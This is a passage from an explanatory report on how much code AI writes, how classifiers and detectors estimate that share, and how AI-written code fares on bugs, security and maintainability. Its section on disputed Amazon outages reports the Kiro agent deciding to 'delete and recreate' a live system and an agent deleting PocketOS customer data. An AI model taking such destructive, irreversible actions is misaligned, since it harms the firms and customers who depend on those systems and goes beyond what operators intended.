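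A duty to disclose triples the number of labelled commits even though AI use stays the same. The ban reduces AI use, but 15% of commits still involve it. None of them are labelled, because anyone who admits using AI will have their work rejected. Stigma can similarly reduce labelling without a formal rule, if contributors expect reviewers to be harsher on labelled code. In the kernel, the number of "Assisted-by" trailers will probably fall from October 2026 even if more developers use AI.

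### From public to private code

Google puts AI's share of its new code at 75%, while about 5% of public commits carry an AI label. Most of that gap could come from how the two figures are counted, rather than from companies using AI far more than open-source developers do. The 5% leaves out all unlabelled AI work, while Google may be able to record what its tools write whether or not anyone labels it.

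Use could still be higher in private code. Companies buy licences for their staff and some set usage targets, whereas a volunteer may have to pay for an agent. Amplifying notes that Copilot has 4.7 million paying users and sells heavily to companies whose repositories are private. Use could also be lower, because public GitHub has many personal experiments where an agent can commit a hundred times a day without anyone objecting. A company with slow security approval, or one that writes software for machines, may use agents much less.

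Labeling rates also differ by programming language. According to Amplifying, 43% of public pull requests in Swift, which developers use mainly for Apple devices, carried an agent label in October 2026, compared with 16% in Vue. A firm could adjust for this by weighting the public figures by the languages it uses.

An employer's rules may affect AI labeling more than the programming language does. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* found labels on 6.8% of commits to packages for Microsoft's .NET platform, the highest rate of any large group. Nearly all the labeled commits came from repositories belonging to Microsoft and its .NET projects. Without those repositories, the rate was 0.9%. Weighting by language would have assigned Microsoft's rate to other .NET firms, and that rate could be several times too high or too low for their developers.

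## Estimating the AI-written share of code with a classifier

Much AI-written code carries no label, but researchers can estimate its share of all code by training a classifier to judge from the code itself whether a model wrote it. Daniotti et al. (2026), in *Science*, did this for functions in the widely used programming language Python. A function is a block of code that does one job, such as checking a postcode. They estimated that AI wrote about 29% of the new Python functions that US developers put on GitHub at the end of 2024.

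Fifteen months later, only about 5% of public commits carried an AI label. The two figures measure different things, but missing labels probably explain much of the gap. A classifier can detect unlabelled AI-written code, but even a low error rate can badly distort the estimate.

### Building and testing the classifier

A classifier needs examples of both human-written and AI-written code. Daniotti et al. took human functions from 2018, before any capable model existed. Because programming styles change, they added functions dated 2022 and 2024 from HumanEval, a family of programming exercises for testing models.

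To produce the AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English, including its inputs and outputs. For the online shop's postcode check, the description might be "takes a piece of text, removes the spaces and returns whether it is a valid postcode". A second model then wrote a function from the description alone. Each human function therefore has an AI counterpart that does roughly the same job, so the classifier can't succeed just by learning which tasks are more common in human or AI code. Using two different models also keeps the AI version from resembling the original too closely.

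*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the same study, reports that there were 4,000 human examples and that the models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini.

The classifier is built on GraphCodeBERT, an existing model that turns a function into a list of numbers reflecting the words and symbols in its code, its comments and how data passes between its variables. A final layer converts the numbers into a probability that AI wrote the function. According to the preprint, the team trained the classifier on 80% of the examples and tested it on the other 20%.

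In the published test, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.96, meaning that it gave a randomly chosen AI-written function a higher score than a randomly chosen human-written one 96% of the time. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. AUC doesn't measure how many human-written functions the classifier wrongly flags, which depends on where the researchers set the cut-off score.

The test examples came from the same process as the training examples, so 0.96 is close to a best case. Daniotti et al. also tried the classifier on code from newer models and from people's real conversations with models. They report that it still worked, though somewhat less accurately, and that retraining it on the newer models' code helped. The newer models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and o3, according to the study's data release, *Data from* (2026). The scores from real conversations cover only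 GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

### The estimates for the end of 2024

Daniotti et al. then ran the classifier on 5 million functions from more than 30 million commits, made between 2019 and 2024 by 160,097 developers. Of these developers, 100,097 were in the US. The other 60,000 came from random samples of 2,000 developers a year in each of five countries. The article gives most of the country figures, and Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, a news release from the lead researchers' institute, adds those for Russia and China:

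| Country | AI-written share, published version | Share in the 2025 preprint |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 29% | 30.1% |
| France | 24% | 23.2% |
| Germany | 23% | 24.3% |
| India | 20% | 21.6% |
| Russia | 15% | 15.4% |
| China | 12% | 11.7% |

The published figures replace those in the preprint, which drew on different samples, with 80 million commits by 200,000 developers. France and Germany swap places between the two versions, so a gap of one percentage point is too small to rank countries by. The figures otherwise match closely, but this is only mildly reassuring because a flaw in the shared method would affect both versions.

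Newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code and the most experienced users for 27%. Daniotti et al. identified men and women by first name and found no difference in their AI use.

These are shares of functions, so a five-line function counts as much as an eighty-line one. The preprint also kept a function only if the commit had changed more than 80% of its lines. If someone at the online shop repaired one line of a long postcode function, the repair would not count. The institute's headline, that AI writes almost a third of "new software code", omits that the figure covers only whole functions written by US developers in public Python projects.

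Daniotti et al. are somewhat more confident in their estimate because Microsoft and Amazon have claimed similar shares for their own code. This is weak support, since companies rarely explain what they count.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

A classifier misses some AI functions and flags some human ones. If p is the true AI-written share, the share it flags is:

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

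Se, the sensitivity, is the share of AI functions that the classifier catches. Sp, the specificity, is the share of human functions that it clears. The first half of the sum is therefore the correct flags, and the second half is the false alarms. Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

The preprint uses the same correction in different notation. Here is what it does when the classifier catches 90% of AI code:

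| Share flagged | Corrected share if Sp is 0.95 | Corrected share if Sp is 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 8.2% | 2.5% |
| 30% | 29.4% | 25% |

Lowering the assumed specificity from 0.95 to 0.90 cuts the estimated AI-written share by about 70% when the classifier flags 12% of functions, but by only 15% when it flags 30%. This is because a classifier with a specificity of 0.90 would flag 10% of functions even if people had written all of them, and 12% is barely above that level.

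Low shares are therefore much less certain than high ones. The institute puts the US share for 2022 at about 5%, but if the specificity were five points lower than the researchers assumed, the correct estimate for that year would be zero. With five million functions, chance errors are already tiny, and adding more functions wouldn't reduce an error in the assumed specificity.

Classifier error affects the estimated rise over time less than the estimated level in any one year. In the table, the increase between the two rows is 21.2 points with the higher specificity and 22.5 with the lower one. These figures are close because most of the error affects both rows equally and cancels out, which happens only if the classifier's error rates stay constant from year to year.

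The researchers had to estimate their error rates from examples they had built themselves, but code from 2020 provides an independent check. No mainstream AI coding assistant existed that year, so the corrected share should be about zero, and the preprint reports 0% for the US. This is good evidence that the specificity was about right for human code written in 2020, but weaker evidence for 2024, because the code people write themselves may have changed by then.

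### Comparing countries

A correction for classifier errors that works for one country can be wrong for another. Suppose AI writes 20% of functions in two countries and the classifier catches 90% of them in both. In the first country, it correctly labels 95% of human-written functions (a specificity of 0.95). In the second, it correctly labels only 90%, perhaps because beginners there learn from textbooks with tidy examples. The classifier then flags 22% of functions as AI-written in the first country and 26% in the second. If the researchers assume a specificity of 0.95 for both, they get the correct 20% for the first country but 24.7% for the second. This false gap of 4.7 percentage points is almost as large as the published gap between the US and France.

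The estimate for a country can also be too low. The preprint's training examples all came from OpenAI's models. If developers in China mostly used other models, the classifier might detect only 60% of their AI-written code. With a true share of 20% and a specificity of 0.95, it would flag 16% of functions, and the standard correction would give an estimate of 12.9%, close to the published 12%.

These error rates are invented, and nothing in the study suggests that they apply to China. Daniotti et al. also offer a good explanation for China's low figure, which is that OpenAI and Anthropic block access there and censorship limits use. But they warn that many Chinese programmers use a rival site, Gitee, so GitHub may misrepresent the country. The US probably did use more AI than China in 2024, since the gap is 17 points, but the exact size of the gap is unreliable. Researchers could estimate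 it better by measuring the classifier's error rates separately in each country, using local code from before 2021 and output from the models people there use.

### How detectors do on unfamiliar code

In other researchers' tests, AI-code detectors have mostly done poorly on code unlike their training examples. For *Droid*, Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025) collected more than a million code samples from people and 43 models, and found that existing detectors did badly on languages and types of software outside their training data. Most were also easy to fool by prompting or training a model to write more like a person, though training the detector on a small number of such samples largely fixed this.

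*AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, was a larger test, with 2 million code samples, 77 models and nine programming languages. The researchers trained a range of detectors on solutions to programming puzzles in Python, Java and C++, then tested them on other code. They scored each detector by macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for human and AI code. F1 is high when a detector finds most code of one kind and rarely mislabels other code as that kind. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scored 0.46 on the full test.

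| Test code | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Familiar languages, familiar type of code | 0.63 |
| New languages, familiar type of code | 0.42 |
| Familiar languages, new type of code | 0.20 |
| New languages, new type of code | 0.21 |

The detectors' performance fell more when they moved from puzzles to research code or general software than when the programming language changed. A detector trained on puzzles seems to learn what puzzle solutions look like, which doesn't help it classify code for something like a payment page. The detectors were built to try out the benchmark, so better ones are possible. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no special training for the task, scored 0.62 on a sample of the same test when prompted to reason step by step.

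All the detectors also wrongly flagged some of the same human samples as AI-written, but at least one detector correctly identified each AI sample. Orel and colleagues think this is because human code is more varied than AI code, so some of it looks unlike any human example in the training data. Such false positives distort estimates most when the AI-written share is low.

Daniotti et al. trained their classifier on Python functions from GitHub and applied it to the same kind of code, so the change in material was much smaller than for these detectors. The benchmark is therefore a poor guide to their classifier's error rate, but it is a strong reason not to run the classifier on Java or on a bank's internal code without new tests. It is also unclear whether the 29% figure holds outside Python.

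### Agents with their labels removed

Some agents label their commits, so researchers can hide the labels and check whether a detector still finds the agents' work. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, October 2026) did this with 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories. The detectors could use the commit message as well as the code, and the best one on the full test had an AUC of 0.859.

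However, agents had made only 5.9% of the commits in that test. In a typical batch of 1,000 commits, the detector would correctly flag 29 of the 59 made by agents and wrongly flag 59 of the 941 made by people, so only a third of its flags would be correct. A project that banned AI and rejected every flagged commit would reject two human commits for each one from an agent.

The same detector could still be useful for estimating a share. It flags 8.8% of commits, detects about half of the agents' work and correctly labels about 94% of the human work as human. Correcting for those error rates brings the estimate back to about 5.9%. But assuming that the second rate, the specificity, is 95%, which is only slightly too high, would give 8.6%. So researchers can use a detector that is far too unreliable for judging one developer to measure a large group, if they know its error rates very precisely.

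Much of the signal came from how agents write commit messages. In the median repository, a typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a human one. When the detector used only the code, its AUC fell to 0.716. When Horikawa and colleagues compared Claude Code's commits with human commits of similar size from the same project and month, the AUC fell to 0.533, barely better than chance.

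This is far below the 0.96 in the *Science* study, which also used code alone. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Horikawa and colleagues examined fragments of changed code, while Daniotti et al. examined whole functions. The "human" commits in the newer test are also just commits without a label. Some surely contain AI code, so the test may have counted some correct flags as mistakes. But the agents' commits came from real projects, with the instructions and later editing that involves, while most of the evidence for the *Science* classifier comes from AI functions generated for research. That classifier's accuracy on the work of 2026 agents could be much lower than 0.96.

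On a smaller sample, gpt-6-sol, a recent and stronger language model, judged the commits about as well as the simpler detectors did, with an AUC of about 0.80.

### Why a detector gets worse with age

Detectors can perform worse when new tools appear. When Horikawa and colleagues left Claude Code out of the training data, their best detector's AUC on Claude Code commits fell to 0.524, while a cruder detector that relied on message length and the size of the change scored 0.702. Performance can also drop without any new tool. One detector's AUC for GitHub's Copilot agent fell from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months, when fewer of the agent's commits carried a standard template. In a count of AI-written code, this drop would look like a decline in use.

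Classifiers can also mislabel code written partly by a person and partly by a model. Orel, Azizov and colleagues tested detectors on code that people had started and a model had rewritten or completed, and the best detector misclassified 58% of it as fully AI-written. Daniotti et al. describe their target as code written with "substantial AI assistance", so the 29% is better read as the share of such code than as the share that AI wrote alone. The estimate could also be too low, because the classifier may miss a model-written function after a developer rewrites part of it.

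People may also start to write like the models. *code_transformed* (2025) found that names in GitHub code had been moving towards the style that models tend to use, with fewer single letters and more words joined by underscores, such as "postcode_is_valid". The paper suggests that models may be influencing how people write, but the trend could equally come from unlabelled AI code in the sample. A classifier has to tell these two apart. If a developer has read thousands of AI suggestions and now writes similar functions by hand, the classifier may flag those functions as AI-written, which would raise the estimated share even if the developer has stopped using AI.

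The differences in style between AI-written and human-written code can be small. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (2026) reports that Python function names averaged 2.75 words in commits with signs of LLM use and 2.45 in others. It also found that LLM-related code mostly used more of the naming style already common in each language. A rule learned from Python would therefore be a bad guide to Java, which has different conventions.

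Changes in human code over time can make a detector look better than it is. Horikawa and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 0.841 when trained against human commits from before coding agents, but 0.792 when trained against human commits from the same period as the agents' work. Part of the higher AUC probably came from telling old commits from new ones. The *Science* classifier has a similar risk, because its human functions date from 2018, several years before its AI functions. The later HumanEval examples reduce this risk, but programming exercises are a poor substitute for everyday code. Retraining helps with new models, but it requires recent code that certainly came from people, which is getting harder to find.

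### Looking for a figure after 2024

The data in the *Science* study stop just before coding agents began to spread in early 2025. The AI-written share of code is probably now higher than the study's estimate of 29%, but its data can't be used to estimate how much higher. Khosravani and Mockus counted more than 320,000 labelled agent commits a month by April 2026, but they did not measure what share of all code these made up.

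Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, ran the detector DetectCodeGPT on eight projects each October from 2021 to 2025. DetectCodeGPT adds random spaces and line breaks to a piece of code and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the code. The drop tends to be larger for AI-written code. In go-github, the detector flagged 82% of the code in 2021 and 70% in 2025. In Guava, the flagged share fell from 57% to 38%.

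AI can't have written most of go-github by October 2021, when Copilot had been available as a preview for about three months. If every flag that year was a false alarm, the specificity for this project was only 0.18. With a sensitivity of 0.90, the correction for 2025 gives:

(0.70 + 0.18 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.18 − 1) = −0.12 ÷ 0.08 = −150%

A negative share is impossible, so at least one of the assumed error rates must be wrong for 2025. Ji and colleagues warn that the early flags aren't evidence of AI use and may come from repetitive code, such as tests. They suggest treating the early flags as a baseline and looking only at changes over time. But this works only if the rate of false alarms stays constant, and a project's mix of tests and other code can change a lot in four years. So the fall in flagged code isn't evidence that developers were using AI less.

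### Did AI users produce more?

With an estimate of each developer's AI use over time, Daniotti et al. could also ask whether people contributed more when they used more AI. They compared each developer with the same developer in other quarters. In the preprint's version, the model is:

log(commits + 1) = β × AI share + developer effect + quarter effect + noise

The developer effect controls for whatever stays constant about a person, such as talent or a habit of making many small commits, and the quarter effect controls for anything that changes for everyone at once, such as a holiday season. The remaining variation shows whether a developer's commits rise above their own average when their AI use does.

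Raising the AI-written share of a developer's code from zero to the US average of 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits per quarter. If the relationship is linear, a developer who went from using no AI to writing all their code with it would make about 12% more commits. Experienced developers accounted for the whole gain. Their commits rose 6.2%, while those of early-career developers did not change significantly.

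The comparison rules out the objection that the sort of people who like AI were always more productive. But like the earlier comparisons of adopters on GitHub, it can't rule out that people take up AI just as they start to code more, for example because they have left a demanding job and begun a hobby project. The preprint describes its design as "not optimized for identifying causal effects".

The classifier might also mistake the code people write in busy periods for AI code. The preprint tested this by repeating the analysis on data from before 2022, when nearly all flags had to be false alarms. Flagged code showed no significant link with the number of commits, which makes this concern less serious. The test doesn't address the problem of the hobby project, because developers with more free time had hardly any AI to take up in those years.

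The true effect could also be larger than 3.6%, because the preprint estimated a developer's AI use at any moment from just eight functions. If a developer has AI write a quarter of their functions, even a perfect classifier would find exactly two AI functions in only about 31% of groups of eight, and none in 10%. This random error makes any real link look weaker, and averaging over more functions did increase the estimated effect. Since this error pulls the estimate down and busy periods may push it up, 3.6% is best read as a sign of a modest positive link.

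The finding on experience contradicts the workplace trials by Cui and colleagues, in which junior developers made most of the gains. Daniotti et al. suggest that senior developers are quicker to understand AI code and spot its mistakes, which is plausible. But the researchers measured experience by years on GitHub, so a programmer with two decades at a bank and a new account would count as a beginner. Early-career developers may also have made gains that the data were too noisy to show. The trials are better evidence of cause because they were randomised, but they covered paid work at large companies, while the *Science* study covered open-source projects.

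AI use was also associated with trying more new combinations of libraries (packages of ready-made code). At the average US rate of AI use, the increase was 2.7%, again only among experienced developers. Daniotti et al. interpret this as people moving into unfamiliar kinds of programming. It could also mean that developers accepted libraries the model suggested.

The study valued the extra output by multiplying the 3.6% rise in commits by the $637 billion to $1,063 billion that it estimates US employers spend on coding work each year. The result is $23 billion to $38 billion a year, or $4 billion to $6 billion if the gain applied only to Python. Both ranges assume that a 3.6% rise in commits is worth 3.6% of the wages, which would overstate the value if the extra commits were small or needed repairs later. The study did not measure code quality.

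## Defects, security flaws and outages

A model could write a third of a firm's code and still leave the firm worse off if the code kept failing. Code can fail in several ways. Suppose an agent fixes the online shop's postcode bug. The fix is correct if the form now accepts postcodes with spaces, secure if nobody can use the form to steal customers' data, and maintainable if another developer can easily change it next year. The service is reliable if the payment page stays up after the release. A fix can do well on one of these and badly on another, so each needs its own evidence.

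### Whether the code does what was asked

Agents now usually produce working code when the task is well specified. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on 450 tasks in seven programming languages, from filling in a single function to rebuilding a large part of a program. Each agent had one attempt at each task, with no internet access or human help. Depending on the model, 73.6% to 91.3% of the solutions passed hidden tests of whether the code worked. The agents did worse when they had more code to write.

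The instructions were far more detailed than most tickets, at about 250 lines for the smallest tasks. A developer who only writes "accept spaces in postcodes" is more likely to be misunderstood. The tests can also miss mistakes, since there were only about 11 per task.

Wu and colleagues had no human programmers do the same tasks. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank, with about 100 participants, that compared people working with and without GitHub Copilot. Those using Copilot finished short Python exercises 42.3% faster, and their code had fewer bugs. There is less evidence from real work, but Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer after firms adopted agents.

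### Code that works but isn't secure

A postcode search can return the right result for every real postcode and still let an attacker read the customer database by typing a database command into the search box. Ordinary tests rarely catch this, because they check what happens when people use the search as intended.

Wu and colleagues therefore also attacked each solution. The best model, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and withstood the attacks on 25.1% of tasks. The other five models did so on 16.4% to 24.7%. Every model produced working code on at least 73.6% of tasks, so at least about two thirds of Fable 5's working solutions were insecure. The agents almost never prevented flaws that depended on an unstated rule. At the online shop, such a rule might be that customers may open only their own orders.

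The instructions never mentioned security, so a developer who asks for it might get better results. But *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) found exploitable flaws in more than 70% of the working code that agents wrote, and concludes that prompting alone is not enough to fix the problem.

Other tests give very different figures. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a test by Veracode, a company that sells security testing, in which 45% of AI-written samples failed and newer models did no better than older ones. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) examined GitHub files that people had labelled as AI-generated and found no identifiable flaw in 87.9% of them.

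| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Tasks with code that works and is secure, by model | 16–25% |
| *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* | Working agent code with an exploitable flaw | Over 70% |
| Veracode | AI-written samples that failed a security test | 45% |
| Schreiber and Tippe | AI-labelled files with an identifiable flaw | 12% |

Much of the difference comes from the choice of code. The first two tests used tasks based on past security flaws, where mistakes are easy to make. Most files in a real program offer fewer chances for them. Schreiber and Tippe's figure also covers only the flaws they could identify, so it may miss some.

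None of these figures shows whether people would have done better. Every scenario in Wu and colleagues' test came from a program with a known flaw, and they kept a security test only if the flawed version failed it, so the original programs would have scored zero. That score would be an unfair measure of the people who wrote them, because no scenarios were chosen from code they got right. The result is good evidence that agents often repeat known mistakes, but not that they make more of them than people do. Some of the researchers also work for Alibaba, whose Qwen model was one of the six tested and was used to help write the tests, though it ranked in the middle.

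Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, compared 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C with versions that three AI assistants wrote from the functions' descriptions. They used static analysis, which searches code for suspicious patterns without running it. In Python, it flagged possible security flaws in 8.0% of the functions by OpenAI's model and 5.6% of the human ones. The AI functions were about half as long, so the gap per line was wider. The models also did worse than people in Java, but in C, where programmers manage memory by hand, the human code had more of the serious memory errors.

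A security finding doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the code. The comparison also favours people somewhat, because human code in a public project may have been through years of review and repair, while the models wrote a first draft from a short description. Most of the models were also old. Improta and colleagues tested the newer Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks and got security findings on about a third, but they had chosen those tasks from the ones most likely to cause trouble. The study is good evidence that the answer depends on the programming language, but weak evidence of how large the gap is with current agents.

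### Counting repairs as well

Models also remove flaws. Sumner's port of Bun fixed 128 bugs and introduced 19 known regressions, so counting only the regressions would give a misleading picture of the agents' effect on the program. In *Project C2*, Brooker (2026) says Amazon has developed a technique that combines AI with mathematical reasoning to find and fix rare bugs in open-source software. Brooker is a vice president at Amazon's cloud business, so this is a vendor's account of its own product.

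*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) found that people had introduced more than 75% of the security flaws in its sample. Whether this favours AI depends on how much of the code AI wrote. For example, if AI had written 10% of the code and introduced 20% of the flaws, its code would have been more than twice as likely to be flawed as human code.

The paper also calculates a net score for each programming language, defined as AI's share of the flaws introduced minus its share of the flaws fixed. A positive score should therefore mean that AI accounts for a larger share of the flaws introduced than of the flaws fixed. But the paper interprets its positive scores, such as 7.6 points for C#, as a sign that AI fixes more flaws than it introduces. Either the definition or the interpretation must be wrong, so the scores can't show whether AI made the code safer.

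### Whether the code is harder to change later

In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) used the difference-in-differences method to compare 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 that had not. They identified the adopters by their Cursor configuration files, and chose comparison projects that used the same main programming language and had been about as active over the preceding months.

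In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but this gain was gone after two months. Static-analysis warnings stayed about 30% higher, and code complexity about 42% higher. The complexity score estimates how hard code is to follow and rises when, for example, a program has many conditions inside other conditions.

A larger program gives the checker more to flag, so more warnings don't necessarily mean worse code. When He and colleagues accounted more fully for how each project grew, Cursor no longer had a significant effect on warnings. It still raised complexity by about 9%. It therefore seems that the code became somewhat harder to follow, and that most of the extra warnings came from there being more code.

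He and colleagues also found that projects slowed down as warnings and complexity built up. This probably isn't the main reason the gain in speed vanished, since they estimated that complexity would have had to rise by around 300% to cancel it. More likely, many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it. The gain persisted in months when developers were still editing their Cursor files.

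Three members of the same group repeated the analysis for coding agents. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, separated projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool from projects that already used an AI editor such as Cursor:

| Measure | Cursor (806 projects) | Agent as first AI tool (401) | Agent after an AI editor (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3% (not significant) | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
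| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Warnings | +30% | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |

Complexity rose in all three groups, even where agents didn't increase speed. But two months before the first agent pull request, complexity in the last group was already higher than expected, so agents can't have caused all of the increase. Most projects in both studies adopted their tools by mid-2025, and later agents may write simpler code.

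Warnings and complexity are also only proxies for how much work the next change takes, which is what a firm cares about. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a review of earlier studies, found that researchers typically infer maintainability from such properties of the code instead of measuring later maintenance work.

Borg and colleagues tested whether using AI to write code affects how easily other developers can extend it. In the first phase of their experiment, developers added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new developers, working without AI, each had to extend one of these solutions, chosen at random. Of the 151 participants across both phases, 95% were professionals. The new developers took about as long, and wrote code of about the same quality, whether or not AI had helped with the original.

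This study is the best evidence that AI-assisted code need not be harder to maintain, but it covers only one feature in one application and dates from late 2024, before agents spread. The first author works for CodeScene, which sells tools for measuring code quality. The result is a bit more credible because the company has little to gain from finding no problem.

A study of agents was even more favourable. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 files that agents had created with 508 that people had created in the same 100 projects over the same period, and followed each file for at least six months. The agents' files needed 181 bug-fix commits, 36% fewer than the 284 for the human files.

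The agents' files may have been better. But as Sawada and colleagues point out, developers may also have avoided code they didn't understand, or never used some of the files. Agents may also have been given easier files to write. People still made 83% of the later changes to the agents' files, so if that code is hard to read, mostly people have to deal with it.

### Two disputed outages at Amazon

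In December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent Kiro deal with a problem in a live system. The agent decided to "delete and recreate" the system, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. This is the Financial Times' account, as summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the account relies on four unnamed people familiar with the matter, one of whom called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

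Amazon blames user error, an employee role with the wrong access settings, and says the same could have happened with any tool or by hand. It says the interruption affected one service, for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. Amazon also rejects the newspaper's claim that a second incident affected AWS.

The two accounts of the December incident differ mainly in what they call the cause. The agent could not have deleted the system without such broad permissions, and the permissions might have done no harm if the agent had chosen a smaller repair. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a clear interest in blaming the permissions. It now requires a second person to review access to live systems, which is a sensible precaution on either account.

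The second dispute concerns Amazon's retail site, which had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure that kept customers from checking out. A briefing note for an internal meeting described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. The newspaper later reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026).

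Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that AI-written code caused none of them. In that one case, an engineer followed bad advice the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. So even for one week at one company, the number of AI outages is zero if only AI-written code counts, one if bad advice counts too, and perhaps more if the first version of the note was right.

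The accounts of what Amazon changed afterwards also conflict. Fortune (2026) relays a report that senior engineers would have to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements and only updated its guidance. Roytburg reports that internal documents obtained by CNBC mention "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shop. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that by November, Amazon had also revised its guidelines for software engineers to stress results for customers over how much AI they use. That revision may have had more to do with the token leaderboards than with the outages.

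### Why a list of outages gives no failure rate

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which AI agents caused harm without any attacker. Cyera sells security software for AI, but even a perfect list would leave out the number needed to judge the risk:

failure rate = changes that caused harm ÷ all changes

The 188 cases can't be turned into a failure rate, because nobody reports the tasks that went well and firms keep many failures private. If the cases came from 10,000 agent tasks, the rate would be almost 2%, and most firms should stop using agents on live systems, but if they came from 100 million, it would be about one in 530,000.

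A survey of organisations has a similar problem. Four in five have had outages as a result of AI code, according to a report described by Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*. That sounds as if AI code usually fails. But suppose each organisation ships 1,000 AI-assisted changes and only one change in 600 causes an outage. The share of organisations with at least one outage is then:

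1 − (1 − 1/600)^1000 ≈ 81%

A failure rate below 0.2% is enough to produce the headline, whether AI or people wrote the changes, so the survey can't show that AI made outages more likely.

People also disagree about who is to blame for an incident. In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, said that an AI agent had deleted three months of customer data in nine seconds. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that Crane blamed Cursor and Anthropic's Claude, while much of the internet blamed Crane. One list of incidents could record this as a failure of AI and another as a failure to restrict access. If an employee had deleted the same data by hand, the French press would probably never have covered it.

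As more developers use AI, it will be involved in more outages even if it causes none of them. If 80% of a firm's changes involve AI and those changes are as safe as the rest, AI will be involved in 80% of the outages. Given Amazon's target for weekly AI use, the company could be right that AI's involvement in the Kiro incident was a "coincidence". The Decoder reports that Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Amazon could support this claim by publishing failure rates for similar changes made with and without AI.

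The comparison would have to allow for other causes, such as staff cuts. Amazon laid off about 30,000 corporate workers between October 2025 and January 2026, and a site with fewer people maintaining it could fail more often whatever tools they use.

### More changes, more failures

Suppose the online shop releases 1,000 changes a month and 5% of them fail, which makes 50 failures. It then adopts agents and releases 30% more changes. If the failure rate stays at 5%, there are 65 failures, also 30% more, although the average change is as safe as before:

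| | Changes | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| After, equally safe | 1,300 | 5% | 65 |
| After, safer | 1,300 | 4% | 52 |
| After, riskier | 1,300 | 6% | 78 |

Even in the third row, where each change is less likely to fail, the shop has two more failures than before. To keep the total at 50, it would have to cut the failure rate to about 3.8% (5% ÷ 1.3). A rise in incidents is therefore weak evidence that AI writes worse code, unless someone also counted the changes.

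There is some evidence that the rate itself rises. DORA's respondents who used AI more also reported more delivery instability. But this is a correlation between people's own estimates. Also, the longer reviews that followed the adoption of agents at many firms may have stopped some bad changes before release.

The total number of failures matters more to the shop's customers than the share of changes that fail. A firm that ships more changes therefore has to make each one safer or accept more failures. The length of each failure also matters. Fifty failures of 30 minutes each add up to 25 hours of disruption, while 65 failures of 10 minutes add up to less than 11. A firm with more failures could still give its customers better service if its staff found and repaired faults faster, perhaps with a model's help in diagnosing them.

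## Use in IT operations

Operations staff for an online shop's payment page watch graphs and alerts, sort tickets by urgency, diagnose faults, change configurations and restore service. A model can help with any of these tasks, but the risks differ. A poor ticket summary wastes a few minutes, while a bad configuration change can take the shop offline.

### One incident, from alert to repair

Suppose that at 20:00 on a Friday, 8% of payments at the shop fail, up from the usual 0.1%. An alert goes to the engineer on call, and an AI tool searches the logs for errors, pulls up graphs for the payment page and the services it depends on, and finds two recent changes. At 17:00 a colleague lowered the payment page's database connection limit from 200 to 20, and at 19:45 the team released the postcode fix.

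The tool ranks the postcode fix as the most likely cause, because the alert came 15 minutes after the release, and proposes a rollback. The engineer reads the collected errors and finds "too many connections" messages, which also affect customers who never typed a postcode. The limit of 20 connections was enough for a quiet afternoon but is too low for the evening's customers. The engineer rejects the rollback and approves the tool's second proposal, which restores the limit to 200. The engineer then watches payments recover before closing the incident.

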